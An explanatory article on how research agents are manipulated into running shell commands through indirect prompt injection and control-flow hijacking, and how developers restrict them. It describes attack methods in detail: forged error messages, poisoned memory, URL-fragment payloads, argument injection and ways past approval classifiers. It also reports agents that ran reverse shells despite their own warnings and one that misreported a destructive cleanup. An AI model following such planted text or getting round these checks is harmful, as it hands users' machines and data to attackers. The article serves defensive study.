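# How research agents are manipulated into running shell commands, and how to restrict them

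## What a research agent is and how text it reads can become a command

A research agent uses a large language model, a program trained to continue text, to find material, read it and write up what it finds. Companies build such agents into search engines, coding tools and office assistants. Many have a research-only role, which means they may search, read and report but are not authorized to change anything or run programs. However, the computer, and often the agent itself, can still run programs, and some of the pages an agent reads contain text written to steer it. That text can lead an agent to run a command when the user asked only for a summary.

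That command usually goes through a shell, the program behind a terminal window. A shell reads a line of text and starts the programs named in it, with the rights of the account the shell runs under. Anyone who controls a shell can do nearly everything that account permits, including deleting files or sending them to another computer.

For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page. The assistant has a tool that fetches pages and, because its developers also built it for programming work, another that runs shell commands. It has no reason to use the shell tool for this request.

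### The agent loop

The model itself only produces text, and conventional software around it does the rest. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the arrangement for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and presents the same loop as the core of every AI agent. For the summary request it runs like this:

1. The software assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, the definitions of the available tools and the user's request.
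2. It converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers standing for fragments of text, and the model generates more tokens in reply.
3. The reply is either an answer for the user or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. At this point the model outputs a call to the fetch tool, with the address of the page.
4. The software carries out the call and appends the result, here the text of the page, to the prompt.
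5. The software sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model outputs an answer instead of a tool call.

A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one so that OpenAI can reuse earlier computation. A page the agent fetched at its second step is therefore still in the prompt at its fortieth, unless the conversation grew so long that the software condensed it.

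Once the page is in the prompt, the model again produces either an answer or a tool call, and the page now helps determine which. Suppose a passage below the article tells AI assistants to run a setup program before they summarise. If the model then outputs a call to the shell tool, the software runs it, because the request is well formed and the tool is available. Nothing in the request records whether the idea came from the user or from the page. OpenAI's *Local shell*, the documentation for a tool of this kind, leaves responsibility with the developer, whose own code executes the commands the model sends. OpenAI advises developers always to confine that execution or to check commands against strict lists of what is allowed and forbidden.

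### Why the model cannot separate instructions from data

One possible remedy is to label the page as untrusted, and software already does something close to this. In the interface that Codex uses, each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority), and the result of a tool call has its own type. But these labels end up as tokens in the same sequence as everything else. Training can make a model give more weight to one role than to another, but it cannot make the model incapable of acting on text that it gives less weight.

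In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the difficulty by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text directly into a query, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and the database will run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the query and the visitor's text separately, so the database engine never interprets the text as an instruction.

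A language model has no separate place to put untrusted text. David C writes that internally "there is only ever 'next token'". Detecting suspicious passages, training models to favour the developer's instructions and marking which parts of a prompt are data all try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one. David C thinks it very possible that developers will never fully fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection. This argument is based on how the models work, without measurements, and it doesn't rule out a future model that very rarely obeys planted text. Rare failures would still matter to a defender because an attacker can try many inputs, whereas a parameterised query prevents SQL injection whatever the input.

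### Two attackers

Prompt injection is direct or indirect, depending on who writes the hostile text. In direct prompt injection, the user types instructions meant to override the developer's. Early work mostly assumed this case. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, where a third party plants instructions in material that an application is likely to retrieve.

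Their test systems included Bing Chat, Microsoft's assistant built on the model GPT-4. Its sidebar in the Edge browser could read and summarise the page a user had open, and the researchers found that instructions on the page affected the model even when a human reader could not see them. This is close to the running example, except that Bing Chat had no shell. Greshake and colleagues also list other ways to get instructions to a model, such as using search-engine optimisation to push a poisoned page up the results, sending emails that an assistant will process, and placing instructions in code in public repositories. A short planted text can contain an instruction to fetch a longer one. The attacker does not always have to specify each step, because the researchers observed, qualitatively, that stating a goal was sometimes enough for the model to work out steps towards it. They compared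 processing retrieved text to executing arbitrary code, which is nearly literal for an assistant with a shell because the text can lead it to run commands.

This third party has no account on the victim's machine and may not know who will read the page. They stand to gain the use of the reader's rights.

The other attacker is the assistant's own user, who is a threat only in some settings. A person who talks the agent on their own laptop into running a command gains nothing, because they could have typed the command themselves. But if a company runs the assistant on its own servers and lets customers ask it research questions, a customer who persuades the agent to run a command gains the ability to run programs on those servers, which the company never granted. Screening web pages for planted instructions doesn't stop this customer, and neither does asking the user to approve each command,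 because the attacker would be the one approving them.

### The confused deputy

Security researchers called this pattern the "confused deputy" long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare gave its compiler, a program that translates source code, permission to write files in the compiler's home directory, SYSX, so that it could save statistics on how customers used the programming language. Customers could also choose a file of their own to receive debugging output. One customer entered the name of the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The customer didn't have permission to write there, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission instead, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

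Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and had no way to express which one it was using for a given file. Security engineers call authority ambient when it applies to everything a program does simply because the program has it. A confused deputy is a program that someone without authority tricks into using its own authority on their behalf.

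The obvious fixes did not work well. Checking for the name of the billing file would have left the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, and banning the whole directory would have blocked people with legitimate access to it. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred what he calls capabilities. A capability both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler keeps a separate one for its statistics. A customer who has no capability for the billing file cannot give the compiler one.

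The assistant with the shell is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. It works for the user but also takes in requests from whoever wrote the page, and the operating system checks only the rights of the account that runs the command. The match is closer in the hosted case, where the customer corresponds to Hardy's customer and the company's server corresponds to SYSX.

Hardy's colleagues could rewrite the compiler so that it stated by whose authority it opened each file, but nobody can rewrite a language model so that it reliably attributes a tool call to one passage of its prompt. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends limiting what it can do, on the assumption that an attacker who controls the text it reads may be able to do anything they could do with direct access to its tools.

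This applies least privilege, the rule that each component should have only the authority its job requires. A page summariser needs only to fetch a page and return text. David C also relays a version of the rule from an exchange between Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, and Baibhav Bista. In this version, a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. A stranger's website has no right to run programs on the user's computer, so by this rule an assistant reading the site should have none either.

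### Where developers can set a research-only role

A developer can set an agent's role in the prompt, in the list of tools or in the operating system's permissions. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users define subagents, which do a side task and report back. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, each subagent is defined in a file. The file's main text becomes the subagent's prompt, and a separate field at the top lists the subagent's tools.

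An instruction in the prompt such as "you only read and report" changes how likely the model is to call a shell tool, but it does not block the call if the model makes it. A privilege boundary has to hold whatever the model outputs, so the prompt cannot be one.

A tool list is a boundary only if the software enforces it. If the list just leaves the shell tool out of the descriptions the model receives, and the software would still run a call that named it, the list is only another form of prompt. If the software refuses every call to an unlisted tool, planted text can still change the model's output, but no shell starts. In Claude Code, a subagent whose definition omits the `tools` field inherits every tool available to subagents, and the program ignores field names it does not recognise. A developer who misspells the field therefore gets a subagent with every one of those tools, and sees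 no error message outside a debugging log.

The list also fails when one of the listed tools can start other programs. Anthropic gives an example of a restricted helper named "safe-researcher", whose list holds three tools for reading and searching files and a fourth, Bash, which is a shell. The documentation describes this helper as unable to edit or write files. The list does leave out the dedicated editing tools, but a shell can write files and start programs by itself. Claude Code's permission rules still apply to the helper, and by default, according to Anthropic, shell commands need the user's approval while file reads do not. This approval step makes the example less exposed than its tool list suggests, but only as long as the user reads the requests and refuses the bad ones.

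Operating-system permissions work at a lower level. The system checks each attempt by a running program to open a file or a network connection, whichever program makes the attempt and whatever text led to it, and it can apply the same limits to any further programs that a shell starts. Anthropic separates the two kinds of control in Claude Code: permission modes determine whether the agent asks before it acts, and the sandbox and other isolation determine what the action can reach once it runs. (A sandbox is an environment that limits what running code can reach.)

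Bolin writes that Codex's sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Tools that a user connects through MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services, run outside the sandbox and must enforce their own restrictions. Codex also describes the sandbox in the prompt, which helps the model work within the limits. Planted text could contradict that description without loosening the sandbox.

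### Shell strings and separate arguments

A detail in a tool's code sometimes determines whether the tool can start other programs. *subprocess*, Python's documentation for starting programs, describes two ways for software to start one. The caller can supply a list, with the program's name first and each argument as a separate item, and the system starts that one program and passes it the arguments. Or the caller can supply a single string and ask for a shell, which then interprets the whole line.

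Shells give certain characters special meanings. Some join two commands, while others redirect output to a file or insert one command's result into another. According to Python's security notes (2019), all these characters are safe to pass on when no shell is involved, but an application that uses a shell must quote them properly to prevent injection.

If the fetch tool in the running example pasted the page's address into a shell string for a download program, an address containing the right punctuation would run a second command. This would happen even though the model never called the shell tool and the tool list looks harmless. Passing the address as a separate argument prevents the second command from running.

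It leaves two others open. First, many programs accept options that change what they do, so an attacker who controls an argument may make a permitted program do something its developers meant to forbid. This is called argument injection. Second, separation helps only if the developer has fixed which program runs. Codex's shell tool takes its command as a list, but the model fills in the whole list, and the first item can be a shell.

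### Four routes from reading to running

The running example shows the shortest route from text to command. The agent that reads the page also has a shell tool, text planted in the page leads the model to call it, and the software runs the command. The "safe-researcher" helper is exposed to this attack unless its approval step stops the command.

Removing an agent's shell does not protect other agents that have one, because it can still pass them work or text. In an example from Anthropic, a main agent can use a delegation tool to start a code reviewer, which can only read, and a test runner, which can execute commands. The reviewer's report goes back to the main agent as text, and if it repeats an instruction from a file under review, the main agent may respond by starting the test runner. Experimenters have produced this effect, called control-flow hijacking, in multi-agent systems.

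A command classified as read-only can still launch other programs. Asking a user to approve every directory listing would be tiresome, so Claude Code, according to Anthropic, approves read-only shell commands without a prompt or a special rule. This depends on classifying commands correctly from their text, and checking the program's name against an approved list is not enough. Some programs for searching, displaying or comparing files accept an option that names another program to run, and some read the same setting from a configuration file, so it doesn't appear on the command line.

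In the last route, the agent writes a file that other software runs later, such as a build script, an editor's settings, or a program that starts at login. Claude Code watches its folders of subagent definitions and, by Anthropic's account, picks up an edited file within seconds. Those definitions can include hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points in an agent's work. An agent that can write to such a folder could therefore arrange for a command to run without calling a shell tool. As precautions, Claude Code ignores hooks in definitions that come from plugins, and Anthropic lists the folder that holds the definitions among its protected paths. However, one permission mode, intended for isolated machines, skips the prompts that guard those paths.

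Even saving a download can be enough to let an attacker run code. Before Python 3.12, a Python program on Windows that opened a shell searched for it in the current folder as well as the system's own. If that folder contained a malicious file named cmd.exe, the program could run it the next time it opened a shell.

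## Experiments in which agents that only read cause other agents to run code

Giving the shell to a separate agent that never opens web pages may not protect a system from planted instructions. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) tested systems divided in roughly this way. A malicious page or file could still get the attacker's code run, because the agent that read it passed the text on and another agent acted on it. The researchers call this control-flow hijacking, meaning that planted content changes which agent or tool the system calls next, instead of only changing one agent's answer.

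### How a false error message gets a file run

In the simplest example, a user asks the system to show the contents of a text file, such as a saved email attachment. An orchestrator, the agent that decides which other agent acts next, gives the job to a file-reading agent.

The file begins with a fake error message. According to the message, the reader lacks permission to view the file and can see its contents only by running it as a program. The attacker's code follows. The reading agent opens the file and reports the result. The report looks like a failed attempt with a suggested fix, so the orchestrator gives the file to the code-running agent, which runs it.

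The reading agent only has to relay text for this attack to work. Triedman and colleagues distinguish the data that agents produce from metadata, such as error messages and progress reports, which the system uses to choose its next step. The attacker writes data that passes for metadata. The reading agent, a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler, relays it to the orchestrator as a report from another part of the system, and nothing in the report shows that an outsider wrote it.

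An orchestrator can't ignore error reports, because real files do sometimes fail to open. These systems are also useful largely because they can try something else when a step fails.

The researchers define the attack in terms of an action trace, which is the ordered list of actions the agents take, where the output of each action helps determine the next one. For the file request, a normal trace looks like this:

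request → orchestrator assigns the file → reader opens it → orchestrator shows the contents

With a malicious file, the trace is the same until the reader opens the file. After that, the attacker's actions replace the rest:

request → orchestrator assigns the file → reader opens it → orchestrator assigns it to the code runner → code runner runs it

Formally, an input hijacks the system if every later action in the trace belongs to the sequence the attacker specified. The experiments checked only whether the system would have run the attacker's code.

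### Systems, models and scoring

The researchers chose three open-source frameworks that need little configuration: Microsoft's AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. In AutoGen, agents for reading files and browsing the web worked with one agent that wrote code and another that ran it. The researchers tested three ways of choosing which of these agents acts next. Magentic-One uses an orchestrator that keeps a ledger of tasks, Selector uses an orchestrator without a ledger, and Round-Robin calls the agents in a fixed order. CrewAI ran with its default orchestrator, and MetaGPT ran with its Data Interpreter, which executes code in a notebook. AutoGen and CrewAI separate reading from running code most clearly, so their results are the most relevant here.

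The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The Gemini models did not work with CrewAI, so the researchers tested only the OpenAI models on that framework.

The experiment used three imitation errors (a Python error, an error from the website software WordPress, and a generic refusal of access) and two wordings of the user's request. Each pairing of error and request had ten runs, for a total of 60 per combination of model, orchestrator and input type. With 60 runs, a measured rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

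The attacker's code was usually a reverse shell, a program that connects to the attacker's computer and gives the attacker a command line on the victim's machine. The researchers did not disguise the code. To record successes safely, they changed the code-running agent so that it wrote a unique string to a file and stopped when it was about to run the attacker's program. As a backup, they ran a server that listened for connections from any reverse shell that started some other way. They also searched the logs and checked them by hand for attacks that had not produced the unique string.

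### How often the attacks worked

In the main web test, the user asked the system to visit a page that led it to download a second file. This file contained the false error message in AutoGen and MetaGPT but was the attacker's program in CrewAI, so comparisons between frameworks are only approximate. The table shows the share of runs in which the attack worked, first for this web test and then for a malicious file already on the user's machine.

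| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% / 97% | 88% / 35% | 88% / 97% | 33% / 3% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% / 95% | 98% / 70% | 78% / 70% | 38% / 20% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% / 87% | 100% / 68% | 73% / 77% | 60% / 0% |
| CrewAI | 62% / 68% | 43% / 48% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% / 8% | 88% / 0% | 14% / 0% | 2% / 0% |

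These rates show that limiting one agent's tools does not limit what the whole system can do. In AutoGen, one agent read files and a different agent ran code. With GPT-4o and Magentic-One, the system still ran the attacker's program in 97% of the local-file runs. To know what a malicious page could do, a developer has to consider the tools of every agent that the reading agent's output can reach.

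Fixing the order of the agents did not help either. Under Round-Robin, no orchestrator chooses which agent acts next, but the web attack still worked in 60% to 100% of runs. The code-running agent still gets its turn, and by then it can see some of the other agents' work, including the reading agent's report.

Triedman and colleagues report an average success rate across models of 45% to 64% for the web results, but this range is unreliable. For AutoGen's three orchestrators, they give web averages of 58%, 64% and 58%, but the per-model web rates printed beside them average about 67%, 70% and 77%. They probably swapped the web and local-file averages, because the local-file rates average 58%, 64% and 58%, and elsewhere they list 67%, 70% and 77% as the local-file averages. MetaGPT's web average should also be 48.5%, not 45%. The per-model rates are more reliable because they are the same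 wherever they appear.

The team tried two more kinds of page on AutoGen. When a single page held both the false message and the code, the attack worked in 0% to 37% of runs, depending on the model and orchestrator. When the page held only a screenshot of the text, the attack worked in 0% to 65% of runs. Defenders who scan a page's text for suspicious passages would miss the screenshot, because that page had no text to scan.

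On CrewAI, the researchers also tested an attack that collected personal information about the user and sent it out. This worked in 3% to 65% of runs. It usually succeeded less often than the reverse shell, which the researchers suggest is because it took more steps. Such an attack can do harm even if the code runs in a container isolated from the rest of the computer, as long as the container also holds the user's data.

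### Comparison with older attacks and direct requests

The researchers tested the same systems with three indirect prompt injection templates from earlier work. The templates succeeded in 0% or 1% of attempts in every reported result. The researchers conclude that control-flow hijacking is a new threat, distinct from indirect prompt injection.

The comparison shows only that these three templates failed and that a false status report worked far better. Like the templates, the false report is text that an outsider plants in content an agent reads, and one version printed in the paper names the agent that should run the file. The researchers wrote their texts for systems with a code-running agent, and older templates might have done better than 1% if they had been adapted in the same way.

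The researchers also asked the systems directly to open a reverse shell. GPT-4o never did, and GPT-4o-mini did in 6% of attempts. The Gemini models never refused outright and ran the code in about 40% of attempts, accounting for 61 of the 67 successful attempts. Systems using GPT-4o still ran malicious code in 58% to 90% of the web tests, so testing how the model responds to openly harmful requests would not have revealed this weakness.

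To check that the systems worked, the team asked them to read harmless files and pages, which they did in 86% to 100% of attempts. With Gemini 1.5 Pro and Magentic-One, the web attack succeeded slightly more often than the harmless page request.

### Cases where an agent noticed the danger

In some runs, the attacker's code ran even though one of the agents had warned about it. In one CrewAI run, the system noted that executing the file could be a security risk, so it made up a harmless stand-in and ran that instead. The stand-in did not contain what the user had asked for, so the system went back to the original file and ran the reverse shell. The authors attribute the cautious reasoning to the orchestrator, but the log they print lists it under the code-running agent's name and shows the orchestrator later giving the order to run the file.

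In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote a reverse shell itself, with a comment warning against running it, and the code-running agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent put warnings in the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered the coding agent to run the code.

Triedman and colleagues do not count how often this happened, so these cases show only that it is possible. The cases also explain why a cautious model in one role may not protect the rest of the system. When one agent refuses, the orchestrator still has an unfinished task and other agents to assign it to. A warning helps only if it reaches the component that decides whether to run the code and that component then stops.

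In another run, the user told AutoGen to describe a harmless file in a folder that also contained several attack files. After finishing, the system went on to explore the folder, found one of the attack files and ran it.

### Memory, loops and checks on a single input

The experiments above mostly follow one request from start to finish. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes demonstrations of attacks that persist between requests or get past a check. Trail of Bits built the demonstrations, collectively called pajaMAS, with Google's Agent Development Kit. It classes control-flow hijacking as a variant of prompt injection. It gives no success rates, so the demonstrations show that the attacks can work but not how often.

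In the basic demonstration, a user asks for a summary of a web page. The web-browsing agent reads malicious content on the page and delegates to a code-running agent, which executes the attacker's code. The browsing agent makes this handover itself, using the kit's tool for transferring work to another agent. That tool gives the browsing agent indirect access to whatever the other agent can do.

A second version uses the system's memory. The web-browsing agent has a tool for saving the user's preferences, and the first page it visits leads it to save a false preference for passing any code it finds on a website to the code-running agent without asking. When the user later asks about an unrelated page that contains code, the stored preference is part of the agent's prompt, and the agent sends the code to be run. Someone investigating only the second page would miss the cause. Trail of Bits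 recommends limiting memory to predefined values where possible. For example, a weather assistant might store only whether the user prefers Fahrenheit or Celsius.

Loops between agents let an attacker build on an earlier success. In the demonstration, the code-running agent can create web pages, the web-browsing agent can visit them, and the web-browsing agent can in turn send work back to the code-running agent. An attack can go round this loop as follows:

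1. The user asks for a summary of a page. The web-browsing agent passes code from it to the code-running agent.
2. That code creates a second page and makes it available on a local server.
3. A comment in the code leads the code-running agent to send the web-browsing agent to the second page.
4. The second page plants the same false preference as in the memory demonstration.
5. When the user later asks about another page, the web-browsing agent sends any code on it to be run.

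No agent in this sequence has to be malicious at the start. One agent's output becomes another's input, and the attack creates a preference that outlasts the original request.

In another test, Trail of Bits gave the web-browsing agent a tool that uses a model to look for attacks in material from the web. The tool did not check the address that the user supplied, so the attacker's instruction got through in the part after the # sign, which normally points to a place on the page. A user could easily paste such an address without reading it, or get it from another agent's output. Trail of Bits therefore recommends putting controls in the software that coordinates the agents, as fixed program steps, because an attacker may be able to manipulate any agent that performs the check.

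### Whether agents trust each other too much

Splitting the work between agents might even make a system more vulnerable. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) offers some evidence for this from a test on AutoGen that was independent of the work by Triedman and colleagues. The experimenters planted malicious emails in a collection from the energy company Enron, one for each of ten questions a user might ask. Each was written to make the system run a script that would steal SSH keys, files that let a user log in to other computers.

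One version of the system was a single agent that could search email, send email, look up contacts and run Python code. The other used Magentic-One, a group of agents in which a retrieval agent had the email tools and separate agents wrote and ran code. When the experimenters made sure the malicious email always reached the system, the single GPT-4o agent ran the script in 2% of attempts and the group did so in 58%. For GPT-4o-mini, the rates were 4% and 54%. When the attacker had to get the email past the search step, GPT-4o's rates were 2% to 4% for the single agent and 56% to 80% for the group, depending on the method.

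Besides dividing the tools differently, Magentic-One has its own orchestrator and way of planning tasks, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of adding agents. But it is evidence against the assumption that moving code execution to a separate agent by itself makes it safer.

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, investigated one possible cause, that models are more willing to obey another agent than a user or a document. They tested 18 models available in mid-2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three arrangements. In the first, a user sent malicious instructions directly to an agent with a terminal. In the second, an innocent user asked a question and the agent retrieved a document with instructions hidden in tiny white text on a white background. In the third, one agent retrieved the document and a second agent, which had the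 terminal, carried out what the first one sent.

The authors counted 94.4% of the models as vulnerable to the direct attack, 83.3% to the document attack and 100% to the attack through another agent. A model counted as vulnerable if the malware ran even once in up to 18 trials, so these percentages are not the chance that a given attack will work. The detailed results allow a better comparison because they list the outcome for each model with each of six malicious prompts. The document attack worked in about 58% of these 108 combinations, and the attack through another agent worked in about 81%.

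Some models changed much more than this average. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran the malware for none of the six prompts when it both read the document and had terminal access, but for five when another agent sent it the command. Claude 4 Opus went from running it for one of the six prompts to five.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply looser security rules to requests from other agents, but their results could have other explanations. In the document attack, the agent with the terminal saw the command surrounded by manipulative text, including demands to act immediately, which may have made the attack easier to recognize. In the split arrangement, it received only the command. Its standing instructions also said that other agents would call on it to complete specific operations, so its stated job was to carry out their requests. Sending the bare command as a user's request, with the same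 standing instructions, would have helped separate these explanations, but the direct attack used the full manipulative text.

The authors then replaced the terminal with narrower tools and tested three of the models again. One tool was meant to run only `ping`, a program that checks whether another computer responds. A single agent that read the malicious instructions could still be led to add a second command after the address, and the tool ran both. In the split arrangement, the attack failed at the handover between agents because the code-running agent extracted the address and dropped the rest.

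The protection failed when the tool was built around a file-search program that has an option for running other programs. All three models then achieved the attacker's goal through the argument injection described earlier, even in the split arrangement. Narrowing the code-running agent's tools can therefore stop an attack that passes through the reader, provided the developer also restricts the arguments.

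### How far the results apply to models from 2026

Triedman and colleagues tested models from 2024, so the rates they found do not show how often current systems would run the attacker's code. Several tests published in 2026 are relevant, but they use older models or measure something else.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested attacks on a six-agent system for analysing financial documents. Instructions passed in messages between agents succeeded in 31% of attempts, and attempts to make the orchestrator send work to the wrong agent succeeded in 32%. Each figure is the highest rate among the three models tested, which were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3. An attack counted as successful if an agent did something outside its permitted role, which need not involve running code. The study is recent but tested older models, so its results are limited evidence about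 recent ones.

Wang and Mannby (2026) tested current products in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*. They ran Claude Code with Opus 5 as the orchestrator and the cheaper Haiku 4.5 as its helper, and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra. The agents answered questions about fictional events from a folder of files, at least one of which the researchers had forged. The researchers measured whether the system gave the wrong answer that the forgery supported, so no code ran in the experiment.

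One forgery imitated a senior archivist's note claiming that people had misread the original record. When Opus 5 read the files itself, it accepted the false claim in 1 of 180 cases. When it had to rely on Haiku 4.5 to read them, it accepted the claim in 20. In Codex the numbers were 0 and 44. A stronger attack on Claude Code, with five forged documents, raised the number from 1 to 75. The errors almost disappeared again when the helper was as capable as the orchestrator, which suggests that the reading model's weakness mattered more than delegation. This matters for research agents because handing the reading to a cheaper model saves money.

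The helpers' reports often left out warning signs. In the five-document attack, Opus 5 pointed out the forgery's missing source information in all 180 cases when it opened the file itself, but Haiku 4.5's summaries mentioned it in only 96. Opus 5 still accepted the false claim in 21 of those 96 cases, so better summaries would not have fixed the problem completely.

One type of forgery worked without a weak helper, as GPT-5.6 Sol accepted it in 172 of 180 cases when reading alone. Explicit instructions planted in the files failed wherever Wang and Mannby tried them. The forgery attack also failed in a code repository, where the orchestrator could check a claim with a quick search. The false error message used against the 2024 models resembles a factual report, as the successful forgeries did, but it also includes an instruction about what to do next, as the failed planted text did. It is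 therefore unclear from this experiment whether the old attack would still work.

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which a user asked OpenClaw, an agent program using the model MiniMax-M3, to free disk space with an installed cleaning tool. The tool's script had a supposedly safe mode but contained destructive deletion commands. The orchestrator read the tool's description without inspecting the script and gave the whole job to another agent. That agent read the script, ran it and reported that it had recovered 476 MB. The orchestrator accepted the report without checking what the script had done. The user had asked for a cleanup, so running some program was part of the task. This was also a single run, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

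## Demonstrations on deployed agents asked only to summarise or review

Commercial coding agents present an attacker with one more obstacle, because risky commands need approval before they run. Originally, the user gave that approval. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced an approval classifier, a model that approves or blocks the agent's proposed actions in the user's place.

Three demonstrations published the same year got past these classifiers, starting from requests to test a library's security, summarise a web page and set up a project. Yet in an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned that summer, all 720 attack attempts failed. Both results can be true, mainly because the testers chose their attacks differently.

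### Why a model took over the approvals

Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users accepted 97% of permission prompts, and it suspects that many were clicking by reflex.

Anthropic also had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked the same commands in 937 (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

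The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where mistakes had no consequences for them, so they may have been less careful than with their own files. The commands were also openly dangerous. An attacker would disguise theirs, so the 89% is weak evidence of how well the classifier handles disguised commands.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, which uses the classifier, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Since then, many people have relied on the classifier without choosing it.

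### What Claude Code's classifier receives and decides

The classifier reviews only some actions. Anthropic's *permission modes*, part of the Claude Code documentation, sets out the order of checks, which in outline is:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, refuse it or force a prompt. It sets aside rules broad enough to permit any code at all, such as one that allows every Python command.
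2. It lets read-only actions and file edits in the project folder go ahead, with exceptions for protected files.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can try another way. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (except read-only lookups) and the project's CLAUDE.md file, which holds standing instructions for the agent. Claude Code withholds the agent's own prose and the results of its tool calls.

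Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains both omissions. The classifier doesn't receive the agent's prose, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action, or the tool results, so that text planted in a web page can't reach it directly. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the user's passwords to an outside address, and the agent tries to follow it. The classifier doesn't receive the file, but it does receive the command that sends the passwords, which the user never asked for.

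The drawback is that the classifier has less information about what a command will do. For example, it receives the command that downloads a file but not the file's contents. It is supposed to judge an action by its real effect, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should evaluate the script. It can do so because the script's text is in the tool call, but it can't evaluate a downloaded script this way.

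By default, the classifier blocks more than twenty kinds of action, including downloading code and running it. Its fast first stage outputs only yes or no and leans towards blocking, and a second stage reasons about whatever the first flagged. In Anthropic's tests with Sonnet 4.6, the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. They missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user said as consent.

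Another component, which Anthropic calls a probe, scans tool results before the agent reads them. If a result looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning but still delivers the content. The classifier can refuse a task when the main agent delegates it to a helper, and it reviews each of the helper's actions under the same rules. If it flags the finished work, though, Claude Code only puts a warning in front of the helper's report. The false error messages that hijacked the laboratory systems arrived in reports of this kind.

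### How Codex's reviewer differs

OpenAI's version, auto-review, reviews only requests that would take Codex outside its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, any command the sandbox already permits runs without review. By default, Codex can read files, edit a given folder and run local commands, but has no network access.

Most actions therefore never reach the reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. An attacker who gets Codex to start a program inside the sandbox doesn't need to deceive the reviewer, and the harm depends on what the sandbox lets the program reach.

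Unlike Anthropic's classifier, the reviewer receives relevant tool outputs, and it can run its own read-only checks. This lets it learn more about a suspicious file, but may also expose it to text planted in that file.

In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that aimed to run code, steal secrets or upload data. The figure fell to 90.2% when the tests also included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues attribute most of the additional misses to cases that weren't serious enough to deny. They also report that people and automated tools had misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they warn that it doesn't guarantee security.

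### Three successful attacks

All three demonstrations used the vendors' automatic approval modes, and in each the agent ended up running code that the attacker had supplied.

| Demonstration | Request | Product | Model | Runs in which the attacker's code ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute, "Friendly Fire" | Security testing of a library | Claude Code 2.1.116, 2.1.196, 2.1.198 and 2.1.199; Codex 0.142.4 | Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8; GPT-5.5 | "Numerous", no count |
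| Johann Rehberger | Summary of a web page | Claude Code, August 2026 | Opus 5 | 60% to 80% across three variants, five runs each |
| veganmosfet | Project set-up | Claude Code 2.1.228 | Opus 5 | 6 of 10 |

Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, published Friendly Fire in July. They took a copy of geopy, an open-source library for looking up places on maps, and added documentation that presented a malicious program as the project's usual security check. They designed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, but it also worked on the other three models without changes. They report successfully repeating it many times but give no totals, so the success rate is unknown.

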